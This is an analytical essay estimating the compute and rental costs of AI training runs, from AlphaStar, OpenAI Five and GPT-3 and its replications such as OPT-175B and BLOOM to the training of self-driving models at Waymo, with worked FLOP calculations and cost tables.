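The twelvefold gap understates the error in the early estimate, because the two estimates describe different runs. The October run was longer and used more TPUs per agent. If the January league also trained about twelve agents at a time, at 33% utilization, it took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The early estimate would then be about 75 times too high, because it counted 25 times too many agents and assumed that the chips ran at peak speed, which overstated the compute by another factor of three.

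### OpenAI Five: one run changed as it went

OpenAI Five learned through self-play, without recordings of human games. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, with five copies of one network each controlling a character. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes around 20,000 decisions in that time. Wins and losses alone would be too infrequent for efficient learning, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate successes, such as collecting resources.

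OpenAI Five's training run began on June 30, 2018, and lasted nearly ten months, including 180 days of actual training. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the program had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by April 13, 2019, when it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. Members of the public then played 7,257 games against it and lost 99.4% of them. OpenAI had simplified the game somewhat by limiting OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written rules to choose which items to buy.

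OpenAI Five's figure of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only learning, while AlphaStar's 2,300 also includes choosing moves, so the two are not directly comparable. AlphaStar used half of its TPUs for learning, which therefore comes to about 1,170 petaflop/s-days if the assumed utilization is right. For OpenAI Five, learning accounted for roughly 30% of the money spent on the run's computing. Another 30% went on GPUs that chose the moves, 30% on processors that ran the game, and 10% on overhead.

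During those ten months, the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with new items and abilities, and the researchers kept changing the network's inputs and available actions. Restarting training after each change would have taken too long, so they developed a technique they called *surgery*, which alters a network without destroying what it has learned. To add units to a layer, for example, they set the new units' incoming connections randomly and their outgoing connections to zero. The enlarged network calculated exactly the same outputs as the old one, and further training could gradually put the new units to use. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries, one of which enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

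### Rerun: better results for a fifth of the compute

After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using the final versions of the game, network and training settings. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of the original's compute. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

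The first system cost more because OpenAI was still working out how to train it. It spent months learning older versions of the game, at first with a much smaller network, while the researchers tried out settings on the live run and undid changes that failed. Surgery preserved the program's skill each time they changed the model, but Berner and colleagues found that the altered model eventually stopped improving at a lower level than a model trained from scratch could reach. They do not report how much of the saving came from each cause.

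OpenAI could not have saved this money by starting with Rerun, because it discovered the final design and settings through the first run. Training from scratch after each of twenty surgeries would not have helped either; the team roughly estimated that this would have taken 40 months.

The fivefold difference probably understates the compute used in the first attempt, because the 770 petaflop/s-days leave out side experiments and any training before the last restart. But an outsider would save less than OpenAI, which could reuse its code and had the same engineers on hand. Someone working from the paper would have to rebuild the training system and find any settings the paper left unclear.

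Rerun's learning GPUs each processed 1,920 game steps per update and together processed about 983,000, so there were 512 of them. They ran for 55 days, or about 676,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $1 to $2.50 per GPU-hour, and with the learning GPUs making up 30% of the bill, Rerun would have cost roughly $2 million to $6 million. The original used about five times the compute, so it would have cost $12 million to $29 million if each GPU worked at the same speed.

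AlphaStar's $3.24 million is best compared with the cost of OpenAI Five's Rerun, because neither run reused agents from earlier experiments. DeepMind had already built and tested one version of AlphaStar by January 2019, but it started the October league from agents that had only imitated humans. The two runs had similar budgets, and neither budget includes the cost of working out what to run.

### Smaller leagues for StarCraft

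The first strong follow-up came from inspir.ai, a company in Beijing, whose program StarCraft Commander (SCC) played two professional champions in June 2020 and beat each 2–0. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) say in *SCC* that the program used an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. Each agent trained on 1,000 simultaneous games, a sixteenth as many as AlphaStar's, and the longest-trained agent ran for 58 days. The network was about a third the size of AlphaStar's. The team had started from DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, before the full method was public, and worked out many of the details for itself.

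Tencent's program TStarBot-X allows a better cost estimate. Han, Xiong and colleagues (*TStarBot-X*, 2020) trained it for 57 days on 144 V100 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores. The 197,000 GPU-hours would cost about $0.5 million at $2.50 an hour, and the processors perhaps another $0.2 million to $0.4 million. TStarBot-X won 24 out of 24 games against two players ranked Master, the second-highest league, and 11 out of 12 against two Grandmasters. The two Masters usually played other races but had to play Zerg, the only race TStarBot-X could play.

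SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, presented its open-source program DI-star in June 2022. SenseTime (2022) claims, without giving a chip count, that DI-star matched top professionals after five weeks and 100 million games. TStarBot-X played 25.7 million games in its run, or about 130 per GPU-hour. At that rate, 100 million games would take about 770,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.9 million. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, since the two programs may differ in network size and game length. SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab* rates the published agent at Master to Grandmaster level, in Zerg-against-Zerg games only.

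| System | What it was trained to play | Best result | Estimated chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | All three races, four maps | Above 99.8% of ranked players on the official server | $3.2 million |
| SCC, 2020 | Terran, one map | Beat two professionals 2–0 each | – |
| TStarBot-X, 2020 | Zerg, one map | Won 11 of 12 games against Grandmasters | $0.5 million |
| DI-star, 2022 | Zerg against Zerg | Parity with professionals, by the company's account | About $1.9 million |

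None of the later programs replicated AlphaStar in full. Playing only one race removes most of the league, since AlphaStar needed four agents for each race, and leaves fewer situations to learn. TStarBot-X could also observe the game without moving a camera around the map. AlphaStar and human players have to move one, and this restriction made AlphaStar weaker in DeepMind's tests.

AlphaStar's training method does not simply scale down, as Tencent found. The team first copied AlphaStar's league on hardware that processed training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Within days, its main agent settled on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole discovered few other strategies. AlphaStar regularly reset its exploiters to the imitation stage so that they would look for new weaknesses. On Tencent's hardware, an exploiter needed more than ten days of training between resets. When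 the team reset the exploiters sooner, they remained too weak to challenge the main agent.

Han and colleagues worked around this by starting some exploiters from particular human strategies and others from earlier exploiters. They also wrote a few rules for the main agent, such as which building to construct after seeing an enemy aircraft. Part of the saving therefore came from giving the program knowledge that AlphaStar had to learn by playing more games.

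The clearest repetition for Dota 2 is OpenAI's own Rerun. Tencent trained strong programs for Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type, but it owns that game and could adapt it freely.

### What stood in the way besides money

The engineering was much harder than for Go. Volunteers could train Leela Zero on home computers because games that arrived late were still useful. OpenAI found that training slowed markedly when the data was only a few minutes out of date, and that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Its machines therefore sent in fragments of unfinished games about once a minute. AlphaStar's machines fetched new parameters every ten seconds. A project with scattered, part-time computers would struggle to exchange data that often.

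Access to the official game server mattered too. StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, let DeepMind enter AlphaStar anonymously on that server, Battle.net, against players who had agreed to take part. The teams behind SCC and TStarBot-X had no such access, so they had to recruit their own opponents and could not obtain an official ranking. Their results come from a few dozen games against people who knew they were facing a program.

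Recorded games were less of an obstacle. DeepMind had worked with Blizzard to release a large set of anonymised replays, along with software for connecting programs to StarCraft (DeepMind, 2019). SCC used 105,034 replays, about a ninth as many as AlphaStar. When Wang and colleagues used just 4,638 of them for the imitation stage, the peak win rate against the game's built-in opponent was nearly the same, although performance began to deteriorate soon afterwards.

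There was also little reason to repeat the full result. OpenAI turned off its own system nine days after it beat the champions. A company that spent millions on a second AlphaStar would have gained a program that played one game, and updates to the game could make it obsolete. The Register noted in 2019 that nobody had shown that AlphaStar's strategies were useful outside StarCraft. Tencent earned billions of dollars a year and could have paid for all three races, so its league was smaller more because of what the project was worth to the company than because of what it could afford. Universities, however, were short of money. Even *mini AlphaStar*, a reduced version for researchers, was hardly trainable on a laptop, according to its developers, who recommended renting a server with a GPU.

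## GPT-3: a run of a few million dollars and those who repeated it

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. A user could describe a task in plain words, perhaps with a few examples, and GPT-3 would often complete it without further training. The final run took about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, and an outsider would have paid roughly $5 million to rent the hardware. GPT-3 had more obvious commercial uses than a program that plays StarCraft, so other organisations had a reason to build their own. By September 2022 about ten companies and partnerships had trained language models of the same class. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers founded to copy GPT-3, had not succeeded.

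### What the run cost

OpenAI published the two numbers that the counting rule needs, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, practically the same as OpenAI's own figure of 3,640. GPT-3's compute is therefore much more certain than that of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaStar, for which outsiders had to guess how long a game lasted or how fully the chips were used.

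The price is less certain. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided, but disclosed neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. The widely quoted figure of $4.6 million comes from Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the GPU rental company Lambda. Li assumed that each V100 would perform 28 trillion operations a second and rent for $1.50 an hour, Lambda's own price:

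3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second) ≈ 1.12 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 355 chip-years

355 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.6 million

Li assumed that the V100 would run at 28 trillion operations a second and called this its theoretical speed. The chip's peak is higher, between 112 and 125 trillion depending on the version, when it uses its special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers. Li knew about these circuits but doubted that they would speed up training by nearly that much. The assumed speed is 22% to 25% of the higher peak, so the calculation implicitly accounts for utilization. At 33% utilization, the run would have taken about 240 chip-years and cost $3.2 million.

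For a company that owned the chips, the cost was lower still. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million. Dividing by 2.2, their median ratio of total compute to final-run compute, leaves about $1.8 million for the final run. Li's figure of 355 chip-years gives nearly the same result. A V100 with its share of the server and network cost about $23,800, and after a year and a half it was worth about $14,700. Charging 32% of that value for each chip-year comes to $1.7 million. Some estimates are much higher, including one from 2022 of $12 million for the final run, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million.

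The same run would be far cheaper on the chips of late 2026. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so

3.15 × 10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 7.9 × 10^8 chip-seconds ≈ 219,000 chip-hours

At $2 to $3 an hour, the price under a long contract, that comes to between $440,000 and $660,000. A thousand H100s would finish the run in nine days. In six years, the price of repeating the run with the same training method has fallen to between a tenth and a seventh of Li's figure.

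### GPT-3 beside the game systems

The table compares GPT-3 with the game-playing systems of 2017 to 2019. The costs cover renting the hardware at prices from around that time and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

| System | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | Estimated rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,640 | $4.6 million |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 league | 2 × 10^23 | 2,300 | $3.2 million, plus $0.5–1 million for processors |
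| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1,860 | $5–9 million |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10^22 (learning only) | 770 | $12–29 million |
| OpenAI Five's Rerun | 1.3 × 10^22 (learning only) | 150 | $2–6 million |

GPT-3 used the most computation of the three training runs, but it was not the most expensive. Each petaflop/s-day cost about $1,300 for GPT-3, about $1,400 for AlphaStar's TPUs, and at least $15,000 for OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's figure is so high because its petaflop/s-day count covers only learning, while most of the money was spent on playing the games. A language model learns from text that people have already written, so nearly all of the money is spent on the computation that trains it.

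*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) similarly puts the compute costs of GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar in the low millions of dollars each, at about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, GPT-3 would have cost $3.1 million. The three costs were close enough that a company able to pay for one run could have paid for any of them.

### The argument that rivals lacked conviction

Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's success was strong evidence for the hypothesis because the model used much the same design as GPT-2. The hypothesis holds that a simple neural network becomes steadily more capable as its developers give it more parameters, data and compute, without needing a new design for each ability. Branwen estimated that the GPT-3 run cost about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100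 million.

If so, money could not explain why OpenAI was alone. Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the chips, the budgets and the people. Branwen wrote that the necessary budgets were "trivial" beside Big Science or investments such as AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. The rivals lacked conviction. In his account, DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with a new algorithm for each piece, and Google Brain preferred work that it could soon put into products. OpenAI had no comparably rich parent and had to bet on a belief that others did not share.

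Branwen also observed that no comparable model had appeared by late October 2020, five months after GPT-3 was announced. Excluding designs that use only part of the network at a time, no one else had even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model that preceded GPT-3.

GPT-3's final training run cost little compared with Big Science projects. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the cost of launching a satellite at $10 million to $500 million, a Mars lander at $1 billion to $3 billion, and running the Large Hadron Collider at about $1 billion a year. The $5 million cost of GPT-3's final run would cover less than two days of running the collider. But physicists have long had ways of sharing such costs, while computer science has seldom needed expensive experiments. No university department can spend $5 million on a run, even if the sum may be trivial to society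 as a whole.

GPT-3's training run cost about as much as AlphaGo Zero's or AlphaStar's. It looks trivial only beside DeepMind's whole programme budget for games, which includes years of salaries and earlier versions, and OpenAI had also spent years and built several models on its way to GPT-3. Waymo's billions are also a programme budget, most of it for things other than training. Comparing training runs alone supports only the more modest claim that DeepMind had already paid for runs of this size when it believed in the result, but that is enough for Branwen's purpose.

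Others argued that summer that AI was in an *overhang*, meaning that the money and chips for far more capable systems already existed but no one had decided to use them. They added perhaps $10 million for staff to GPT-3's $5 million of compute and compared the total with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. One of these companies could therefore buy a model 100 times larger for $1 billion, less than 3% of that yearly spending. Cheaper chips could lower the cost of compute. A V100 bought for $10,000 and written off over a year came to about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, while a $1,000 gaming card could in theory provide the same amount of compute for about $25.

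This argument came with a forecast that Google, Facebook and others would start such projects within months. Nine months later, nobody had announced a run close to 100 times the size of GPT-3. The forecaster admitted that people with large budgets had been much harder to persuade than expected. That fits Branwen's diagnosis, but engineering difficulty is an equally plausible explanation. The theoretical price of $25 assumes that gaming cards work at full speed in a training cluster. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and the exchange gets harder as the cluster grows. A run 100 times larger is therefore harder to carry out than company budgets alone would suggest.

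### Who matched GPT-3, and when

Matching GPT-3 itself took less than the overhang argument demanded. The best-documented cases show large differences in who paid.

| Model | Developer | Date | Source of money or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020 | Google's parent company |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | Announced May 2021 | A company with about $13 billion in assets |
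| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | Announced August 2021 | A start-up that had raised $34.5 million |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Published May 2022 | Meta |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Released July 2022 | French public compute grant |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | Announced August 2022 | Chips from the start-up Zhipu AI |

Gopher is the most awkward case for Branwen's test. DeepMind finished training it only seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but did not publish it for another year. In October 2020, when outsiders could see no rival to GPT-3, DeepMind was already well on its way to building one. Gopher beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 100 tasks, 81% of those DeepMind compared. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, later recalled that DeepMind began enlarging its language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave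 the work an organisational push. So DeepMind had more conviction than outsiders could see, and had gained some of its experience by hiring from OpenAI.

Google Brain fits the diagnosis better. Google published PaLM, a clearly stronger model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, almost two years after GPT-3. A former Google engineer who had worked with language models said that labs like Google's had the resources to build a GPT-3 equivalent even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Microsoft and Nvidia, Baidu, and the Chinese server maker Inspur had all announced very large language models before Google published PaLM.

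HyperCLOVA and Jurassic-1 are less certain matches for GPT-3. HyperCLOVA is hard to compare because it was a Korean-language model and estimates of its compute range from a sixth of GPT-3's to well above it. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters. If its final run cost about as much as Li's estimate for GPT-3, AI21 Labs spent an eighth of all the money it had raised on that run.

### OPT-175B: the recipe repeated by a rich company

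OpenAI let people use GPT-3 over the internet but did not release its parameters, so Meta set out to reproduce it closely so that researchers could study a model of this kind directly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained nine models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Meta took most of the settings from OpenAI's paper but assembled its own text, because OpenAI had not released the text it used. Meta's collection came to about 180 billion tokens from books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions. The largest model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which meant repeating much of the text.

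The run used 992 A100s, each performing up to 147 trillion operations a second, or 47% of the chip's peak. *opt 175b*, a page of technical notes on the run, puts the total at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, over a third more than the counting rule gives for a model of this size. The run probably saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. This repeats the forward pass, which costs money without improving the model. It also raises the factor in the rule from 6 to 8, giving a total of 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

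At that speed, the work takes about 34 days. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's next family of language models, also assumes 34 days in its estimate of OPT-175B's energy use. The run actually lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, and the chips did useful work for only 52% to 59% of that time.

Meta's published logbook shows where the rest went. The engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and they replaced more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Each restart lost the work done since the last saved copy, and for manual restarts the engineers also had to test machines to find the faulty ones.

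The training itself also caused interruptions, because the model's error sometimes shot up instead of falling. The engineers then returned to an earlier copy of the model and reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each correction shifts the parameters. They also lowered the limit on the size of corrections and tried a simpler training algorithm, which they abandoned when progress stalled. GPT-3's paper gave them a learning rate to start from but didn't explain how to recover a run that went wrong.

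The logbook's bill of $1.98 million covers only 33 days, but with downtime the run took 56 to 63. Reserving the cluster for that whole period would have cost $3.4 million to $3.8 million at the same rate. All the compute in the project, including experiments and smaller models, is estimated to have cost about $6 million. Nineteen people signed the paper, and about eleven of them built the main model, compared with about 25 for GPT-3.

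OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, was a reasonably good copy of it. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 16 standard language tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and both families of models gave erratic results on the other three. With examples, its average results were somewhat worse than GPT-3's. Part of the gap may come from the tests, since the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one task even when it ran OpenAI's own model. OPT-175B was better at recognising hate speech, possibly because its training data included so much unmoderated discussion, but also showed slightly more stereotyped bias.

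### BLOOM: the same class of model on a public grant

The BLOOM project reached this size without a large technology company. It began when GENCI, the French agency for public supercomputing, granted time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The AI company Hugging Face and language researchers in France started the collaboration and soon opened it to others (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and several hundred contributed.

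BigScience built its own 1.6-terabyte collection of training text rather than copying GPT-3's. The collection covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, because most earlier models had learned mainly from English. The model is almost exactly GPT-3's size. Its final run took about 126 days on 384 A100s, nearly four times OPT-175B's computing time. Using fewer chips mainly added time rather than expense. BigScience's cluster also seems to have been more reliable, with one or two chip failures a week.

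Branwen cited a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them, because physics had more prestige. BLOOM is a counterexample, although it came two years after GPT-3 had demonstrated the value of large training runs. BLOOM's grant was worth about $3 million, which a national research agency can easily afford.

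But the grant covers only the computing. Employers paid most of the contributors, and others volunteered, so the full cost of BLOOM is unknown. Engineering skill was also scarcer than the list of participants suggests. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who led much of the technical work, thought only about three people had done the core engineering. Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOM was competitive on many tests and improved with further training, but it did not clearly match GPT-3 in English. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, probably no model that anyone could freely download was clearly better than GPT-3.

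A university team similarly trained GLM-130B on borrowed chips. Zhipu AI offered computing time in late April 2022, and the run began on 768 A100s in early May. The developers reported slightly better results than GPT-3's on three sets of tests, which they had probably chosen to show the model at its best.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, was founded to copy GPT-3. According to Le Scao and colleagues, it was the only non-corporate organisation outside China developing large language models before BigScience. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and performed worse than GPT-3.

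EleutherAI stopped there because it ran out of compute. It spent almost none of its own money and relied on chips from CoreWeave, a cloud company. The final run used an estimated 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's total. Each A100 performed 117 trillion operations a second, so the run took about 220,000 chip-hours, while a full copy of GPT-3 would have taken about 750,000. At the $2.50 per chip-hour implied by Meta's logbook, the additional 530,000 chip-hours would have cost about $1.3 million, a small sum for any large technology company but more than EleutherAI could pay.

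A lack of skill can't explain much of the gap either. Two people did most of the work, and they achieved a utilization of 38%, not far below OPT-175B's 47% and BLOOM's 48%. They used only about a third of their compute on preparation. Stella Biderman, one of the two, attributed this largely to the models of one to six billion parameters that the group had already trained. She added that the team lacked the resources for much testing and had probably been a bit lucky.

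EleutherAI could not spread the work over thousands of home computers, as the volunteers behind Leela Zero had done, because almost all the work of training a language model needs closely connected chips. Li calculated that GPT-3's parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The largest GPU memory at the time was 48 gigabytes.

### A threefold saving from better scaling laws

In March 2022 DeepMind published a finding that would have helped EleutherAI. GPT-3's designers had relied on an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. That law favoured large models. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* applies it to GPT-3's compute and obtains an ideal size of 127 billion parameters, not far from the 175 billion that OpenAI chose. DeepMind trained a large number of models and fitted a new formula:

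error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it reads more text.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third 0.25, so the predicted error is 2.00. Most of the error that OpenAI could still have removed came from too little text. A model with only 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, has the same predicted error, with terms of 0.14 and 0.17. Its compute is

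6 × (1.5 × 10^10) × (1.17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

or a third of GPT-3's. On H100s in late 2026, at the same utilization and rents as before, the run would cost roughly $150,000 to $220,000.

That is only slightly more compute than EleutherAI had used for GPT-NeoX-20B. If the formula is right, the group could almost have matched GPT-3's error with the chips it already had, by training a somewhat smaller model on about four times as much text as GPT-3 used. Collecting that much text takes work, but it costs much less than a large cluster. The smaller model would also have been easier to train and cheaper to run.

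Models that predict text equally well may still perform differently on some tasks. However, when DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with fewer parameters and more text, Chinchilla did considerably better. The finding came too late for OPT-175B, which had finished training in January.

### What held the others back

The cases suggest that different organisations faced different obstacles. Google had the chips and the money, so other priorities best explain its delay. Meta could also easily have afforded to copy GPT-3 earlier. Branwen's argument was largely right for companies of this size, although DeepMind's secret progress shows how easily outsiders can mistake silence for disbelief. OpenAI also made the decision easier for everyone else by showing that the method worked. Before GPT-3, a laboratory had to risk millions of dollars on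 a run that might produce nothing new.

For smaller organisations, access to chips mattered more, and experience determined how far the chips would go. A rough model of a developer's compute budget makes it possible to compare the two:

budget = cost at peak speed and full rent × share of full rent paid × (total compute ÷ final-run compute) ÷ utilization

In 2022, running GPT-3's training computation on A100s at peak speed and the full rental price would have cost about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory might own its chips at a cost equal to 30% of the rental price, use twice the compute of the final run in total, and reach 50% utilization. It would then need about $1 million. A less experienced team might pay 63% of the rental price on a one-year commitment, use five times the compute of the final run because of failed attempts, and reach 30% utilization. It would need about $8.6 million.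 Cheaper access to chips accounts for a factor of two in this gap, and experience for a factor of four.

These inputs are guesses, and EleutherAI did much better than the inexperienced team in the example, but the example helps explain why the same model could be a minor project for one organisation and impossible for another. It seems that by September 2022 no university, very small company or independent group had matched GPT-3 on its own. Those that took part in a successful project got their chips from a company or a government.

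Matching GPT-3 also did not put anyone at the frontier. PaLM appeared a month before OPT-175B and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged, generally performed better in all their settings. Meta soon had to spend more, using 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop its LLaMA models, according to their paper. That comes to more than seven million chip-hours, over nine times the total for OPT-175B's final run, and four or five times the total for OPT if its experiments took as much compute as that run.

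## Self-driving cars: billions spent, little of it on a training run

The self-driving company Waymo was one of the investments that Branwen compared with GPT-3 in 2020, and its $2 billion funding rounds, for a product much further from the market, were also part of the overhang argument. Investment in self-driving has since grown to tens of billions of dollars, most of it for robotaxis, which have no driver. But these budgets cover whole programmes, and the little that companies disclose about training suggests that a single run can cost a tiny fraction of them, though Tesla may be an exception.

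### What the programmes have cost

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo first took outside money in 2020, raising about $3 billion, and then raised $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in October 2024. Its largest round, in February 2026, raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

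Much of this money came from Alphabet, the parent company of Waymo and Google, which took part in every round. Before the 2026 round closed, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet would supply about $13 billion of the $16 billion, leaving about $3 billion for other investors. Waymo confirmed Alphabet's participation but did not give the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Alphabet (2026) says only that it funded the "significant majority".

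Alphabet reports Waymo's losses only as part of Other Bets, a division that also contains the health company Verily, the internet provider GFiber and several smaller businesses, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. The yearly figures below come from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, and the latest quarter's from Infobae.

| Period | Revenue of Other Bets | Operating loss |
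|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.53 billion | $4.10 billion |
| 2024 | $1.65 billion | $4.44 billion |
| 2025 | $1.54 billion | $7.52 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $0.37 billion | $2.05 billion |

The division lost $16 billion in the three full years. Waymo probably accounts for most of that, but its own losses would be more than $16 billion if the division's other businesses together made a profit.

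General Motors bought Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, in 2016 for at least $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. By December 2024, when it stopped funding robotaxis, GM had invested more than $10 billion according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), or nearly $10 billion according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Both figures exclude money from Cruise's other shareholders, who still owned about 10% of the company. GM expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year, according to the press release quoted by CleanTechnica (2024).

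Wayve, a London start-up that supplies driving software to carmakers instead of running its own taxis, has needed less money. It raised $1.05 billion in May 2024 in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

### No public breakdown

None of these figures shows how much was spent on staff, vehicles, sensors, maps, operations or compute. Alphabet separates employee compensation from other costs for its two main divisions, but for Other Bets it publishes only revenue and the operating result.

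In the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet recorded a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation in connection with Waymo. Adding the division's revenue to its loss gives total costs of about $9.05 billion for the year, so this charge, which excludes ordinary salaries, made up 23% of the total. Alphabet booked most of the charge as research and development, which makes that heading a poor measure of spending on computing.

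The loss includes an unspecified amount for Waymo's own computing, because Alphabet charges its divisions for the technical infrastructure they use. It doesn't include the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, even though Waymo has used one of them, Gemini, to train part of its driving system.

Vehicles and operations must be taking a growing share of the money. Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and Waymo also has to keep detailed maps of every city it serves. By October 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Cleaning, charging, repairing and insuring those cars costs money that doesn't go toward training models.

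### Comparing like with like

Waymo's $16 billion round in 2026 was about 3,500 times Li's $4.6 million price for GPT-3's final training run, but the ratio means very little. Waymo can spend its capital over several years on everything from engineers to tyres, while Li's figure covers only the rent for one set of chips during one successful run.

Including staff costs makes the comparison somewhat fairer. The overhang argument's estimate for GPT-3's compute and labour together was roughly $15 million. GM spent an average of about $1.2 billion a year on Cruise, about 80 times as much. This still compares a whole company with one project, so OpenAI's total budget for the year would be a better match. Self-driving would almost certainly still have been more expensive in 2020, but by a much smaller factor than 3,500.

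By 2026 the order had reversed. Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, had total costs of about $2.4 billion between July and September. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure alone in the same quarter. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in those three months, mostly on data centres and AI chips, TechCentral.ie reports, which is about 25 times what it lost on Other Bets.

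### What a driving model takes to train

The best public evidence for comparing individual training runs is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Waymo tested whether driving models improve with compute as predictably as language models do.

The models receive a simplified description of a street scene: the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users over the past five seconds. They don't process camera images, because a separate system has already found the cars and pedestrians. They predict how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds, treating small movements as tokens and predicting them one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

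The team trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. The data came from human safety drivers, who drove 5.6 million miles over 447,000 hours. The team cut the recordings into 541 million overlapping examples.

These numbers are enough for a rough count of the operations. Each example has 673 tokens that describe the scene and 176 tokens of movement. One part of the network, with three-sevenths of the parameters, processes the scene, and the other part processes the movements. One pass through all the examples with the largest model would therefore take about

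6 × (1.18 × 10^8) × (3/7 × 673 + 4/7 × 176) × (5.41 × 10^8) ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The compute used after training also supports this figure. The team adjusted each trained model to follow a route, using 10^15 FLOP, a thousandth of what the smallest model needed for training. The smallest runs therefore took about 10^18 FLOP. The seven compute levels span more than two orders of magnitude, so the largest runs took more than 10^20 FLOP.

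A run of 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/2,100 of GPT-3's compute, would take a little over 100 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization and cost $200 to $300 at late-2026 rental prices. Even if all 84 runs had been this large, together they would have used 4% of GPT-3's compute and cost less than $30,000. Small models often use chips less efficiently, so the real cost could be several times higher, but it would still be tiny for a company of Waymo's size.

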